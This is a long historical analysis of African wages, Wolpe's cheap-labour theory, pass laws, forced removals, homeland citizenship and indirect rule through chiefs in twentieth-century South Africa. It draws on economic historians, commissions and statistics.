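The economic historian Charles Feinstein, whom Nattrass and Seekings cite, calculated that doubling African miners' pay in the early twentieth century would have cut the gold mines' dividends and taxes by almost two-thirds. Much of the ore was deep and poor, and the mines could not pass higher costs on to customers because the gold price was fixed. Up to 1932, investors earned about 4.1 percent a year, roughly what they could have earned elsewhere.

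However, Feinstein took white miners' pay as given in his calculation. In 1921 the average white miner earned about twelve times as much as the average African miner, counting the food and lodging that Africans received. For most of the interwar period the ratio was about ten to one. Nattrass and Seekings argue that the mines could have paid Africans more if they had been able to reduce the white wage bill. Mine owners tried to replace white workers with cheaper ones, but white miners resisted with strikes and, in 1922, an armed revolt. The state also kept most skilled and semiskilled work closed to Africans. Low African wages thus helped to fund white wages and public revenue as well as dividends, and helped to keep open mines that might otherwise have closed.

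### Sixty years of flat pay and a sudden rise

Lucas agrees with Wilson that black gold miners' real wages did not rise between 1911 and 1971. This period included a world war, a long industrial boom and a massive strike by African miners in 1946, which the state suppressed. White miners had a recognized union throughout, and by 1970 they earned more than twenty times as much as black miners.

Between 1971 and 1978, the real wages of more than half a million nonwhite miners tripled. Over the same years, the share of South Africans in this workforce rose from 38 to 62 percent.

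The rise in mine wages began with the gold price, which climbed in real terms to 2.9 times its 1971 level by 1974 and 6.7 times by 1980, after governments stopped fixing it. New directors at the Anglo American Corporation, the most powerful of the mining groups, pushed for higher wages from about 1971, and the Chamber of Mines agreed. Newspapers in South Africa and abroad were reporting on the mines' "starvation wages". Managers also hoped that better-fed workers would produce more and that fewer would leave for good after one contract.

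Foreign labor became unreliable only after this. In 1974 a plane carrying Malawian recruits crashed, and Malawi's president, Hastings Banda, stopped further recruitment. The number of Malawians on the mines fell from 140,000 that year to 2,000 in 1977. Recruitment from Mozambique also dropped sharply after the liberation movement FRELIMO took power there in 1975, though scholars disagree about whether the new government or the mines caused the drop. That same year, riots in the compounds reportedly killed about 200 people after Lesotho made its miners defer part of their pay. The mines now wanted more South African workers and had to raise wages further to get them.

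In the numerical example, losing half the labor pool would not by itself have raised the wage. With each worker still worth 60, the mines would have returned to hiring 200,000 men at 40. If a higher gold price made each worker worth 100, the mines, acting as a single buyer, would pay 60 with either pool, hiring 400,000 men from the original one or 800,000 from the doubled one. In this simplified example, the gold price determines the wage, and the loss of the Malawians only reduces the number of men hired. The example leaves out the mines' wish to depend less on foreigners, which in Lucas's account kept wages rising after 1974.

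In early 1973, tens of thousands of black factory workers in and around Durban went on strike for higher pay, although almost any strike by Africans was illegal. They won some raises, and the strikes added to the pressure on employers elsewhere, who had reason to fear that their own workers would follow. It is hard to say how much the strikes influenced the mines, which had already decided to pay more.

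When mine pay tripled in the 1970s, South Africans came forward in large numbers, including Zulu men who recruiters had thought would never work underground. By 1979 the mines had more applicants than jobs. This counts against the Transvaal Labour Commission's 1904 conclusion that higher pay would reduce the supply of labor because Africans had so few needs. The commission had recommended restricting their access to land instead. Higher wages were not the only cause of the increase in applicants, because the government was also removing large numbers of people from white farms to the homelands, where they had few other ways to earn a living.

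Collusion explains the earlier decades of flat wages much better than it explains the period from 1978 to 1980. The mines kept real wages almost constant in those years, at least at first, although too many people were applying for jobs and a single employer that cared only about profit would have cut wages. Some mining houses wanted to lower wages, while others wanted to raise them further. Lucas thinks that the companies remained sensitive to accusations of exploitation, which would also explain why they paid foreigners the same as South Africans.

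By then the labor market had changed. Knight suggested that South Africa might have moved from a scarcity of labor to a surplus, the opposite of Lewis's model. He warned that if jobs grew more slowly than the labor force, more people would crowd into reserve farming. Unskilled wages would then fall or, if institutions and politics held them up, the gap between people with and without jobs would widen. Nattrass and Seekings write that the gap did widen. Miners' pay rose while a growing number of homeland residents could find no work.

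### Wolpe's theory of the reserve subsidy

Wolpe's theory is about what workers cost rather than how they bargain. Wolpe (1972), in *Capitalism and Cheap Labour Power*, started from Karl Marx's idea that wages must in the long run cover the cost of maintaining the workforce. This includes the worker's food and bed, but also the upbringing of the children who will replace him. If his family has a farm, the employer does not have to pay all of it:

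wage + reserve income = subsistence

Suppose a migrant and his family need 100 a month, including 40 to keep him alive at the mine. If his wife and parents produce food and other goods worth 60 in the reserve, a wage of 40 is enough. A family with no land would need a wage of 100.

The Chamber of Mines, which represented the mine owners, told a government wage commission, which reported in 1944, that unskilled workers had to go home after their contracts if the mines were to hire them for less than other industries paid. If the workers settled on the gold fields instead, the Chamber said, "the subsidiary means of subsistence would disappear".

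Besides supplying food, relatives in the reserves looked after children, the old and the sick, and the miner himself between contracts. This care was also a subsidy, because it saved employers and the state the cost of pensions and sick pay. Women provided most of this care. Migrants also had reason to keep up their ties to the reserves, since they had nobody else to rely on when they could no longer work.

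To keep wages down, the reserves had to produce enough to help support a family but too little to keep the men at home. Wolpe argued that the ban on white land purchases in the reserves, which liberal historians had seen as some protection for Africans, also protected the supply of migrants who had plots to go back to. He allowed that Parliament may not have intended this effect. The rule of one man, one plot had a similar effect because it slowed the growth of a landless class.

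This condition matters because farm income does not automatically lower wages. A family with good fields can refuse a bad job, as many African farmers in Southern Rhodesia did when they sold grain to the mines instead of working in them. Wolpe's equation gives the lowest wage on which the migrant labor system could continue. Taxes, the shortage of land, and the employers' agreement not to outbid each other help explain why workers accepted a wage that low.

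### From subsidy to force

In the example, when income from the reserve falls, the wage must rise by the same amount or the family will go short.

| Reserve income | Wage needed to reach 100 | Family's total if the wage stays at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 30 | 70 | 70 |
| 10 | 90 | 50 |

Wolpe argued that South Africa moved down this table between the 1920s and the 1940s. Before 1929 a Transkei family of five already earned only about £4 a year from selling produce. The reserves' output was also shared very unequally. A commission reported in 1948 that nearly a third of families in the Ciskei had no arable land, and that in one district 29 percent of married men had no cattle. The later Tomlinson Commission found that an eighth of reserve families received almost half of the income earned there. More and more workers also had no farm to support them, because they had settled in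 town. The urban share of the African population rose from 12.6 percent in 1911 to 23.7 percent in 1946.

In the 1940s these pressures turned into open conflict. By Wolpe's figures, African strikes took up almost ten times as much working time in that decade as in the 1930s. Squatter movements and bus boycotts spread in the towns, and there was unrest in the reserves. Large English-speaking businesses, including the mines, favored limited reforms. But better pay for Africans would have had to come out of profits or the privileges of white workers. White workers and the rising Afrikaner business class preferred tighter control, and their party won the 1948 election.

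Wolpe argued that apartheid was a new way to keep labor cheap after the old one had failed. The government banned African strikes and refused to recognize African unions. It used labor bureaus to send workers where employers wanted them, and it tightened the pass laws. If a family needed 100 to live on, for example, the reserves had kept the wage at 40 by supplying the other 60. As this income disappeared, the state kept the wage near 40 by preventing workers from demanding 70 or 90.

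The homelands policy fits this account in some respects. If the government had wanted to restore the subsidy from farming, it could have accepted the Tomlinson Commission's plan to spend £104 million on the reserves over ten years. It rejected that plan and in 1961 adopted a five-year plan for £57 million, with two-thirds for building towns and only £7.3 million for soil conservation. It also encouraged factories to open in white areas just outside the homelands, where the minimum wages set for other regions did not apply. By 1968 these factories employed about 100,000 Africans. Workers could live in a homeland and travel to work each day, so employers had cheap labor without long-distance migration and with little farming to support it.

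Wolpe tentatively suggested that the government made the Tomlinson decision because it feared both a new class of landless people and a new class of prosperous African farmers. Reluctance to spend money on people without votes would explain the decision just as well.

### Testing the theory against the harvests

Wolpe's evidence on production was limited. For example, he cited a government report that put the reserves' maize harvest at 3.7 million bags in 1934, 1.2 million in 1936, and 3.0 million in 1939. Swings this large over five years probably reflect the weather more than the long-term condition of farming.

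Simkins (1980), in *Agricultural production in the African reserves of South Africa, 1918-1969*, set out to test Wolpe's claim with a continuous record. The record runs from the first national agricultural census to the late 1960s, when farming ceased to be almost the only economic activity in the reserves. He observed that most scholars agreed that the reserves' harvests had declined, even though they disagreed about much else. The date of the decline is less settled. The estimate Mosley cites places most of the fall in output per head after 1955.

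Wolpe argued that apartheid was created to replace the subsidy to wages that farm production in the reserves had provided. The late fall in that production is a problem for his argument. The National Party took power in 1948 and passed much of its labor legislation by the mid-1950s, before most of the fall. The state then carried out its large betterment schemes and moved great numbers of people into the reserves, which put more pressure on the land, so apartheid itself may have destroyed the subsidy.

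His argument about distribution is stronger. Average output can hold steady while a growing number of families have no land, and maize grown in the Transkei would not have helped a factory worker who had lost touch with his relatives there. For these people, the subsidy had ended by the 1940s.

A declining harvest also does not show who or what caused it, a question Knight and Lenta (1980) raised in the title of *Has Capitalism Underdeveloped the Labour Reserves of South Africa?* Population growth on a fixed area of land would tend to reduce output per head under any economic system. But Parliament had fixed the area of the reserves, and many of the men who might have improved the fields were away at work.

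Anthropologists found a different weakness in Wolpe's argument by studying individual households. In the 1970s Colin Murray worked in Lesotho, and Andrew Spiegel in Lesotho and the Transkei. *Articulations of kinship and capital in Southern African anthropology* (White 2025) brings their findings together in a reassessment of Wolpe. Both saw households change over a lifetime. A young couple lived mainly on the husband's wage. By middle age they had used his earnings to acquire fields and livestock, and could depend more on farming. When his career ended, they needed money again, from their sons or from the bridewealth that sons-in-law paid. The most successful farming households were therefore often those with the best access to wages.

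If migrants' wages paid for reserve farming, it is less clear that farming subsidized those wages. White replies that Wolpe had already described the subsidy as disappearing by the 1940s, so evidence from the 1970s does not contradict Wolpe. This defense only partly works, because Lacey found that families in the Ciskei were already buying cattle and implements with their sons' earnings before 1930. Wages and farming probably supported each other from early on, with wages buying oxen to plow the fields and harvests making it easier to live on low wages. Moll accepts that reserve farming supplied some of what migrants and their families consumed early in the century.

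A further difficulty is that most black miners were foreigners by the early 1970s, and South African reserves did nothing to feed their families. Their own villages may have done so, and in this sense Wolpe's equation can also apply to Mozambique or Malawi. But the mines then relied heavily on rural households that the South African government neither preserved nor controlled.

### Did apartheid serve capitalism?

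The argument about harvests was part of a larger one about who benefited from apartheid. Liberal economists mostly thought that racial policy interfered with the market, and that employers would otherwise have hired and paid people according to their productivity. Many expected economic growth to weaken racial policy. Wolpe and other Marxists answered that the economy had grown quickly under white rule because the state supplied employers with cheap and obedient labor.

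Employers' interests differed a good deal. White farmers had perhaps the most to gain from restrictions on movement. They employed more unskilled workers than any other industry and paid the lowest wages, and Knight argues that limits on farmworkers' movement helped keep those wages down. Workers who could leave for the towns would have had better offers. The mines could recruit abroad, so they depended less on keeping South Africans out of the cities. Nattrass and Seekings likewise conclude that the state did more to secure cheap labor for farms than for mines.

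Manufacturers benefited from weak unions but were hurt by the color bar. Mhlongo, in *Black Workers' Strikes in South Africa*, describes how the growth of factories conflicted with the job reservation law of the 1950s, which kept certain skilled and semiskilled work for whites. The country had too few whites to fill these jobs, so employers relied on immigrants. Low African wages also limited the number of people who could buy manufactured goods. These losses mattered because by about 1970 manufacturing contributed more to national output than gold mining and farming combined.

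White voters also demanded policies that employers would not have chosen. In the mid-1920s, an official commission found that skilled workers in construction and engineering on the gold fields earned about five times as much as unskilled ones, compared with at most one and a half times as much in Britain. The government at the time wanted state employers to replace African workers with better-paid whites, and it protected industries with tariffs partly so that they could afford to do the same. These policies raised labor costs, so reducing employers' costs was not the state's only aim. Nattrass and Seekings call cheap African labor "only one half of the story", the other half being the effort to give whites the living standards of Australia or Britain.

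Mine owners' dislike of parts of apartheid does not contradict Wolpe's theory. He knew about it, and in his account the mines and much of big business lost the political contest of 1948, and an alliance of Afrikaner capitalists and white workers created apartheid. A better objection is that this kind of alliance needed votes and a shared idea of white supremacy to hold it together, and the theory treats both mainly as means to economic ends. The mine owners' wage agreements are direct evidence of how they kept pay down, but there is no comparable evidence that declining harvests led the National Party to adopt apartheid.

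White accepts Wolpe's account of wages but considers its weakest part to be the claim that southern Africa was exceptional. Families everywhere raise and care for workers without pay, and women do most of this work. Without it, employers would have to pay more or the state would have to provide the care. South Africa differed in using the law to keep workers hundreds of kilometers from the people who did this work. White extends the argument to the present, suggesting that state grants for children and old people now help support households that supply low-wage workers. This is harder to establish, because when millions of people are looking for work, employers can find low-wage workers whether or not the workers' families are subsidized.

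## Passes, forced removals and the loss of citizenship

Influx control, the system of pass laws and permits that decided which Africans could live and work in towns, kept migrants apart from their families. In the early 1920s a commission on local government in the Transvaal stated the principle behind it, that Africans should be in town only while whites needed their work and should leave when they "cease to minister to the needs of the white man". Savage (1984), in *Pass Laws and the Disorganization and Reorganization of the African Population*, describes how slowly officials applied this principle. A 1923 law let towns restrict entry, but by 1937 only eleven did so systematically. During the Second World War, when factories needed workers, the government suspended the controls in many areas. Jan Smuts, then prime minister, said that stopping the movement to town was like sweeping back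 the ocean with a broom. In 1948 an official commission agreed that total segregation was impractical, but the National Party took power that year and rejected its findings.

### One worker's papers

In the 1970s, a twenty-year-old man from the Ciskei who wanted a factory job in Pietermaritzburg, in Natal, had to carry a reference book, which Africans called the *dompas*, or stupid pass. The 1952 act that introduced these books had "abolition of passes" in its title, and officials later insisted that passes no longer existed. Any policeman could demand to see the book, and a central bureau kept each holder's fingerprints and details.

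The legal way to the job went through a labor bureau, a state office that registered workers and placed them with employers. Registration became compulsory in 1964. The bureau could approve a contract for one year at most, after which he had to go home to renew it. If he went to town without the bureau's permission, he could stay for 72 hours. Dugard (1980), in *South Africa's "Independent" Homelands*, sets out the four grounds on which section 10 of the urban areas law let an African stay longer:

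- continuous residence in the town since birth
- ten years' continuous work there for one employer, or fifteen years' continuous lawful residence
- being the wife, unmarried daughter or minor son of a man who qualified in either of these ways
- permission from a labor bureau

The first three grounds gave people "section 10 rights", the closest an African could come to permanent residence in a town. The man from the Ciskei had almost no chance of earning them. Under regulations of 1968, the trip home at the end of each contract counted as a break in employment, so even ten years at the same factory did not qualify as continuous work. His wife could not join him either, because her right to live in town depended on his.

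Women came under the system later than men. Officials began issuing them reference books in 1956, and from 1964 a woman from outside could enter a town only on a visitor's permit or a labor contract. *Tightening the Noose* (Yawitch 1984) describes an attempt to separate women who had urban rights from rural women more and more permanently. Enforcement was harshest around Cape Town, where the government gave workers it classified as Coloured (of mixed descent) preference over Africans. Officials and police there arrested 9,715 women and 6,297 men under the pass laws in 1982, although men outnumbered women three to one among Africans living there legally.

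If the police caught the man from the Ciskei in Pietermaritzburg without a valid permit, he might go to court and then to jail. Officials could also "endorse him out", or order him to leave town, without a trial. From 1972 the police took many of those they arrested to "aid centers", where officials checked their papers and decided what to do with them. In 1977 the police brought 167,380 people to the centers. Officials released more than half without prosecution, found work for about 20,000 and sent about 32,500 to a homeland.

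According to the CIA handbook, the authorities investigated or tried about 5.5 million people between 1967 and 1979 and forcibly removed the vast majority, though many soon came back. The share is smaller in the aid centers' figures, but these are hardly reliable. Minutes of a 1974 meeting, which a reporter later obtained, record that senior officials meant to have the centers' statistics "coloured" to give a good impression. The figures also leave out people whom courts convicted and sent away.

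Prosecutions under the pass laws reached 693,661 in the year to mid-1968, almost 1,900 a day. In 1970 there was one prosecution for every 24 Africans in the country, including children. By 1980–81 the number had dropped to 171,435. Savage attributes part of the drop to the aid centers, which by his estimate kept about 96,000 cases a year out of court, but he does not think the controls had loosened. The government had largely stopped building family housing for Africans in the towns in the late 1960s, and a worker without a house could not bring his family, even if his papers allowed it.

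The government brought some townships into homelands by redrawing boundaries, without moving their residents. In April 1977 it made KwaMashu, a Durban township of about 200,000 people, part of KwaZulu. Its residents kept working in Durban but now officially lived in a homeland. Commuting from other homeland settlements was much harder. Some workers in KwaNdebele got up at three in the morning to reach their jobs in Pretoria and came home as late as eleven at night.

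### Who had to move

Influx control dealt mostly with individuals, while removals affected whole households and communities, many of which had lived in the same place for generations. In a 1967 circular, the department in charge of African affairs told officials that "no stone is to be left unturned" in resettling "non-productive" people in the homelands, including the old, the unfit, widows and women with dependent children.

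Most of the people removed came from white-owned farms. Farmers who had once wanted tenants were buying machinery and needed fewer workers, and the state helped them evict families who farmed on their own account. Others were removed from "black spots", the official term for places where Africans held legal title to land in areas meant for whites. The government also removed people when it exchanged African land for white land to consolidate a homeland into fewer pieces. It closed African townships and moved the residents to new ones inside a homeland. It also cleared land for dams, roads and military sites, and for a buffer zone between Venda and Zimbabwe.

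The table compares the CIA handbook's figures with estimates that Savage collected from other researchers.

| Type of removal | CIA | Estimates in Savage |
|---|---|---|
| Farm tenants and squatters | 1.3 million | 668,000 or 1.3 million since 1960 |
| "Black spots" | Nearly 350,000, 1960–79 | 454,000, 1960–79 |
| Homeland consolidation | 300,000, 1970s | no figure |
| Towns | 175,000, 1970s | Up to 993,000, 1960–72 |
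| Dams, roads, military and border areas | 150,000–200,000 since 1960 | no figure |

The handbook links all 1.3 million farm removals to a ban on tenancy in 1975. Savage's longer period is more believable, because the share of Africans living on white farmland fell fastest in the 1960s. Both columns are incomplete, and a family could move more than once.

### Why the totals differ

The CIA's categories add up to about 2.3 million, the number that the US Embassy in Pretoria reported for the whole period since 1948. Yet nearly all the CIA's figures start in 1960 or later, and the figure for towns covers only the 1970s. Town removals in the 1960s were numerous enough to explain why the Black Sash, a white group opposed to apartheid, estimated about 3 million.

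Evans reports that the government relocated 2.5 million people to new settlements in the homelands or on their edges between 1960 and 1980. This figure comes from the Surplus People Project, which documented removals across the country in the early 1980s. The project is also the usual source for a larger total of 3.5 million. Overcoming Apartheid's *Forced Removals* gives that total for 1960 to 1983 and mentions more than 860,000 people moved under the Group Areas Act, which divided towns by race. Many of them were Indian or Coloured and had no homeland to go to. If the 3.5 million includes everyone moved under the Act, it leaves about 2.6 million others, close to Evans's figure. Abel (2019), in *Long-Run Effects of Forced Resettlement*, uses 3.5 million for people relocated to rural homelands between 1960 and 1980. That is probably too high for the homelands alone, and 2.5 million is the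 safer figure.

Population estimates provide a rough check on the total of 2.5 million removals. The economist Charles Simkins estimated that the homelands had 4.7 million residents in 1960 and 11.3 million in 1980. His national figures show the African population growing by about 82 percent over those twenty years. At that rate, the homelands would have had 8.6 million residents in 1980, some 2.7 million fewer than he estimated. That difference is large enough to make the total plausible, although it includes people who moved by choice, children born after a removal, and residents of townships like KwaMashu.

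Savage reproduces Simkins's estimates of where Africans lived:

| | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towns outside the homelands | 25.4% | 29.6% | 28.1% | 26.7% |
| White farming areas | 34.9% | 31.3% | 24.5% | 20.6% |
| Homelands | 39.7% | 39.2% | 47.4% | 52.7% |

The towns' share fell by only three points after 1960, and the number of Africans living in them rose from about 3.4 million to 5.6 million because the whole population was growing. The white countryside's share fell much further. In *Ethnic nationalism and structural unemployment*, Colin Murray similarly concluded that the state could not stop people from leaving the homelands but had managed to concentrate a growing share of Africans there. Women were more likely than men to live in a homeland throughout the period, and by 1980 almost 56 percent of them did.

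The official 1980 count of 155,000 people in Qwaqwa may have been far too low. A field study that Evans cites put the population at 400,000 in 1982. The population can hardly have more than doubled in two years, so one of these numbers must be badly wrong. South African censuses often missed people, and the 1970 census may have missed half the population of Soweto, the group of townships outside Johannesburg.

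Most of Qwaqwa's new residents came from white farms, many of them nearby. Some families left a farm before the owner could evict them, which allowed officials to describe the move as voluntary. Removals from towns were often more violent. Police rounded up households, sometimes at gunpoint, and put them on government trucks without telling them where they were going. The first arrivals at places such as Dimbaza and Sada in the Ciskei found one-room huts with no running water, sanitation or clinic. Many children died of malnutrition and disease. Families who received wages from elsewhere managed better. As schools and houses appeared, some young adults moved to the settlements from farms to get away from their elders.

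### From resident to foreigner

The government could also make people foreigners without removing them from their homes. The first step was the *Bantu Homelands Citizenship Act, 1970* (Government Gazette, 1970), which made every African in the country a citizen of some homeland. Being born or living in a homeland was enough, as was speaking its language, being related to its people or sharing a "cultural or racial background" with them. Someone who disagreed with the choice of homeland could appeal to the minister, whose decision was final, but could not choose to have no homeland.

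At this stage homeland citizenship did not replace South African citizenship. Section 2(4) stated that a homeland citizen would "remain for all purposes a citizen of the Republic" and would not be an alien. When a homeland became nominally independent, section 6 of its independence statute made everyone in certain categories a citizen of the new state and ended their South African citizenship. The Transkei's categories covered people born elsewhere to a Transkeian father, and Xhosa speakers who belonged to no other homeland. Someone "culturally or otherwise associated" with such people could also be included.

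So a woman who was born in Soweto to Xhosa-speaking parents and had never seen the Transkei could be a South African on 25 October 1976 and a foreigner the next day, without applying for or signing anything. The Ciskei's citizens lost their South African citizenship in the same way on 4 December 1981, "by operation of law", as the Supreme Court of Appeal put it. Dugard estimates that the first three independence acts took South African citizenship from some seven million people. The Ciskei's assigned population brings the total to about eight million.

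The statutes mentioned language and culture and avoided the word "race". Dugard knew of no white, Coloured or Asian person who had lost citizenship under them, though some people in these groups must have spoken Xhosa or Tswana.

The woman in Soweto lost her citizenship but kept her other existing rights, including any section 10 rights. In one case a court relied on this protection to let a Bophuthatswana national who lived in Pretoria practice as an attorney. But the protection did not cover any children the woman had after independence. Under a 1978 amendment, they had no more right to live in town than a foreigner's children.

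In the same year, the government let Africans with section 10 rights take 99-year leases on their houses, as a sign that it accepted their presence. The opposition member Helen Suzman asked in parliament how a child who might not be allowed in the area could acquire such a lease. Ministers replied that they did not intend to exclude these children, but they did not change the law.

In theory, people who had lost South African citizenship could regain it in two ways. One was ordinary naturalization, but this required a person to be likely to assimilate with "the European inhabitants", which ruled out Africans. The other was to become a citizen of a homeland that was not yet independent, which made the person a South African again until that homeland also became independent. By the end of 1979, 1,474 people had done this.

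### A vote somewhere else

The government took away Africans' citizenship to counter their claim to a vote. Africans already had no vote for parliament, but as long as they were South Africans, their exclusion was plainly discrimination among citizens. Once they belonged to other countries, the government could compare them to Turkish workers in Germany, who voted in Turkey if at all.

Connie Mulder, the minister responsible for African affairs, told parliament in February 1978 that if the policy ran its full course, "there will be not one black man with South African citizenship". He said parliament would then have no moral obligation to accommodate Africans politically. In 1961, Hendrik Verwoerd had said that he would have preferred not to break up the country, but that under foreign pressure doing so was a way of "buying for the white man his freedom".

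In the 1976 debate on the Transkei, an opposition speaker objected that people would get political rights "where they can have no influence" on decisions in the rest of South Africa (Hansard, *House of Assembly*, 1976). The government argued that nobody became stateless, since each person received a new nationality. Dugard answered that, under international law, nationality should reflect a real connection between a person and a state. Because no other country recognized the Transkei, it could not protect its citizens abroad.

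Dugard also thought this policy kept Pretoria from gaining the recognition it wanted. Other governments might have accepted an independent Transkei if its citizenship had not been compulsory for people with only a remote connection to it. Instead, independence looked like a device for getting rid of black South Africans. The Transkei's leaders complained that South Africa did not treat their citizens like other foreigners. This was one reason they broke off diplomatic relations in 1978, though they restored them two years later.

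Foreign status was immediately useful to the police and the administration because immigration law let the government deport an alien without giving reasons or facing court review. In August 1978 the government deported Pindile Mfeti, a trade unionist, to the Transkei "in the public interest". Three years later, when lawyers were defending people arrested under the pass laws in squatter camps around Cape Town, the authorities avoided the courts by deporting 3,666 people to the Transkei as foreigners within about six weeks.

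### Where the controls gave way

Many of the people officials sent away came back. In August 1981 the minister Piet Koornhof estimated that 85,436 of the 199,600 Africans in greater Cape Town were there illegally, and most observers thought the true number was higher. In some other towns, perhaps half of the African population had no right to be there.

J. Lange's 1979 calculations, reprinted by Savage, help explain why. They compare the income of a worker who stayed in a homeland with what the same person could gain by working illegally in a city for part of the year and spending the rest in jail.

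| Year in the city | Ciskei to Pietermaritzburg | Lebowa to Johannesburg |
|---|---|---|
| Nine months' work, three in jail | 702.7% | 255.0% |
| Six months' work, six in jail | 468.5% | 170.0% |
| Three months' work, nine in jail | 234.2% | 85.0% |

Lange presented these percentages as increases in income, but they rise in exact proportion to the months worked, which suggests that they do not subtract the income a worker gave up at home. If so, the man from the Ciskei would still more than double his income after nine months in jail, while a worker from Lebowa in the same position would lose slightly. With six months of work, both came out well ahead. A worker whom Savage quotes said, "The countryside is pushing you into the cities to survive". Each removal to a homeland added another person looking for work there, which made the illegal trip to town more necessary.

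Employers disagreed about what they wanted from the system. Posel, in *Influx control policy and the interests of manufacturing and commerce*, discusses a dispute over the 1950s. Some scholars held that manufacturers profited from a plentiful supply of cheap migrants. On another reading, industry needed a settled urban workforce, and influx control helped by limiting the number of newcomers competing for jobs. Each view could be true of some firms, since a worker who leaves every year is cheap to hire but expensive to train. Scholars had taken official descriptions of the labor bureaus too much at face value. Greenberg, in *State against the market in South Africa*, counted his own earlier work among the accounts that described a smoothly running system.

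After the uprising that began in Soweto in 1976, the government appointed the Riekert Commission to review the controls. Its 1979 report proposed more freedom for Africans who already had urban rights and stricter exclusion of everyone else. *Review Pass Laws* describes the report's plan to move enforcement off the streets, where arrests were highly visible, and into workplaces and housing. Employers who hired someone illegally could be fined R500. A 1982 bill would have raised the fine tenfold, but the government withdrew it after protests from whites as well as blacks.

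In 1980 Koornhof suspended the 72-hour limit in Pretoria as an experiment. Prosecutions there fell from 44,874 in 1979 to 14,325 in 1980. Local officials were uneasy, and the government ended the experiment in mid-1981.

By 1985 the government was considering letting Africans with section 10 rights own houses outright, according to *Influx Control and 'Urbanisation'*. In April 1986 it announced that it would abandon influx control, and that year parliament repealed section 10 and the pass laws. Under the new policy of "orderly urbanisation", people could move to town if they found an approved place to live.

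The repeal removed the most hated controls, but police could still use other laws against people who had nowhere legal to stay. *New Pass Laws* notes that the suspension of the pass laws did not cover trespass, for which the authorities had charged 87,555 people in 1985. Housing was so short that many newcomers had little choice but to trespass on the land where they settled.

South Africa restored citizenship in stages. The *Restoration of South African Citizenship Act, 1986* (Government Gazette, 1986), enacted that June, allowed only certain citizens of the four nominally independent homelands to become South Africans again. The *Restoration and Extension of South African Citizenship Act* (Polity, 1993) extended this from 1 January 1994, less than four months before the first election in which Africans could vote for the South African parliament on equal terms.

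## Chiefs and assemblies made answerable to Pretoria

The government told Africans to vote in the homelands, but in most homeland assemblies voters could choose only a minority of the members. Chiefs held most of the other seats. The government recognized and paid the chiefs and could dismiss them, so they had strong reasons to satisfy Pretoria, whatever their people wanted. The government built this system between 1927 and 1963, replacing councils that had little power but a larger share of elected members.

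The most important of these was the Transkei's General Council, or Bunga, from the Xhosa word for "discuss". In most of the 26 districts, landowners and taxpayers elected four of the six members of a district council, and each district council sent three members to the Bunga (Hammond-Tooke, *Chieftainship in Transkeian Political Development*, 1964). With three paramount chiefs, this gave the Bunga 81 African members, who sat with 27 white magistrates. The Bunga had its own engineering and agriculture departments and spent local taxes on roads, fences and hospital care. It could only advise on policy, and the magistrates reviewed its resolutions before the government saw them.

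Accounts differ on how outspoken the Bunga was. Butler and colleagues write that its African members continually opposed segregation. In 1936 one member compared the government's land settlement to buying an ox and offering as payment "a horse that was already yours". Evans says the Bunga refrained from criticizing the government, and Hammond-Tooke had the impression that speakers tried hard not to offend the white officials present. Members may have attacked particular laws while avoiding a break with the government. Their caution later made the Transkei attractive to officials looking for a place to start self-government.

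Chiefs had a small part in this system. The Cape had annexed the Transkei in stages between 1879 and 1894, soon after its last frontier war. It saw chiefs as possible leaders of the next rebellion, so it deliberately weakened them and ruled through white magistrates and paid headmen. Chiefs kept the right to hear civil cases under customary law, but anyone who lost could appeal to the magistrate.

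### The governor-general as supreme chief

The Orange Free State gave chiefs no official recognition, while Natal governed through them and made the head of the white government their supreme chief. South African History Online's *Land Act, Traditional Authorities and Native Affairs Department (NAD) 1913–1953* attributes the Native Administration Act of 1927 to the government's wish for a single system. According to Hansard, a member complained during the debate that the bill had "one outstanding defect" because it did not expressly make the governor-general supreme chief. The act as passed gave him that title in Natal, the Transvaal and the Orange Free State.

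The governor-general represented the British Crown but acted on the advice of the white cabinet. As supreme chief, he could rule Africans by proclamation, recognize or appoint anyone as a chief or headman, define their powers, and depose them. *Act 42 of 1956* later made him supreme chief of all Africans in the country, including those in the Cape.

Chiefs also came to depend on the government for their courts. The South African government's *Black Administration Act, 1927*, as it was later renamed, allowed the governor-general to authorize a chief to decide civil claims under customary law and to try certain offenses. By 1944 the act allowed fines of up to two head of cattle or £5. Anyone the chief convicted could appeal to the white native commissioner, who could hear new evidence and change the sentence. The governor-general could withdraw a chief's authority to hold court at any time.

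This was indirect rule, or government through chiefs whom the state recognizes, pays and can dismiss. Evans links the act to official fear of the Industrial and Commercial Workers' Union, which was organizing in the reserves as well as in towns. Ministers hoped stronger chiefs would hold back this kind of politics. But the act also weakened the local councils and assemblies through which commoners could restrain a chief. A chief could therefore gain power over his people while becoming less independent of the government.

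### The "toy telephone"

In the Cape, some African men could still vote in parliamentary elections, though fewer and fewer qualified. The Representation of Natives Act of 1936 removed them from the common voters' roll. It provided for white representatives to speak for Africans in parliament and created a Natives Representative Council to advise the government. The council had twelve elected and four nominated African members, along with six white commissioners. The secretary for native affairs, a civil servant, chaired it.

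Africans disagreed about whether to take part in the council. Members of the African National Congress (ANC) and the Communist Party hoped to use it as a national platform and perhaps win small improvements. The Unity Movement, a left-wing group, called for a boycott of all such bodies and a policy of "non-collaboration".

The council did give Africans a platform. Butler and colleagues describe it as the first and last official body to recognize that Africans across South Africa had common interests. Its members raised land, segregation, conditions in the towns and the council's lack of power, with little practical result. They called it a "toy telephone" because they talked and nobody in government seemed to hear them.

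In 1946 the council suspended its work indefinitely and demanded proper representation and an overhaul of racial legislation. The following year it rejected the Smuts government's offer of slightly wider powers, saying the offer still rested on "the principle of permanent separatism". The dispute was still unresolved when the National Party won the 1948 election, and in 1951 Hendrik Verwoerd, as minister of native affairs, abolished the council.

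Govan Mbeki, an ANC and Communist Party leader, had sat in the Transkei's council, the Bunga. He believed that the government turned to chiefs because the council had allowed educated Africans from different regions to meet, compare grievances and reach a common position against segregation. A system that divided Africans by tribe would, in his view, make that harder. Verwoerd gave some support to this reading in 1959, when he told parliament that the council had created "the wrong impressions in the minds of the Bantu masses" ("Bantu" was by then the official word for Africans).

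### From councils to tribal authorities

The Bantu Authorities Act of 1951 set up three levels of government in the reserves. The lowest was the tribal authority, in which a chief governed with councillors whom he and the local white commissioner appointed. The commissioner could veto the chief's choices. Members of several tribal authorities formed a regional authority, which could run schools, maintain roads, make bylaws, levy taxes and impose fines. A territorial authority supervised the regions. White officials kept final authority at every level.

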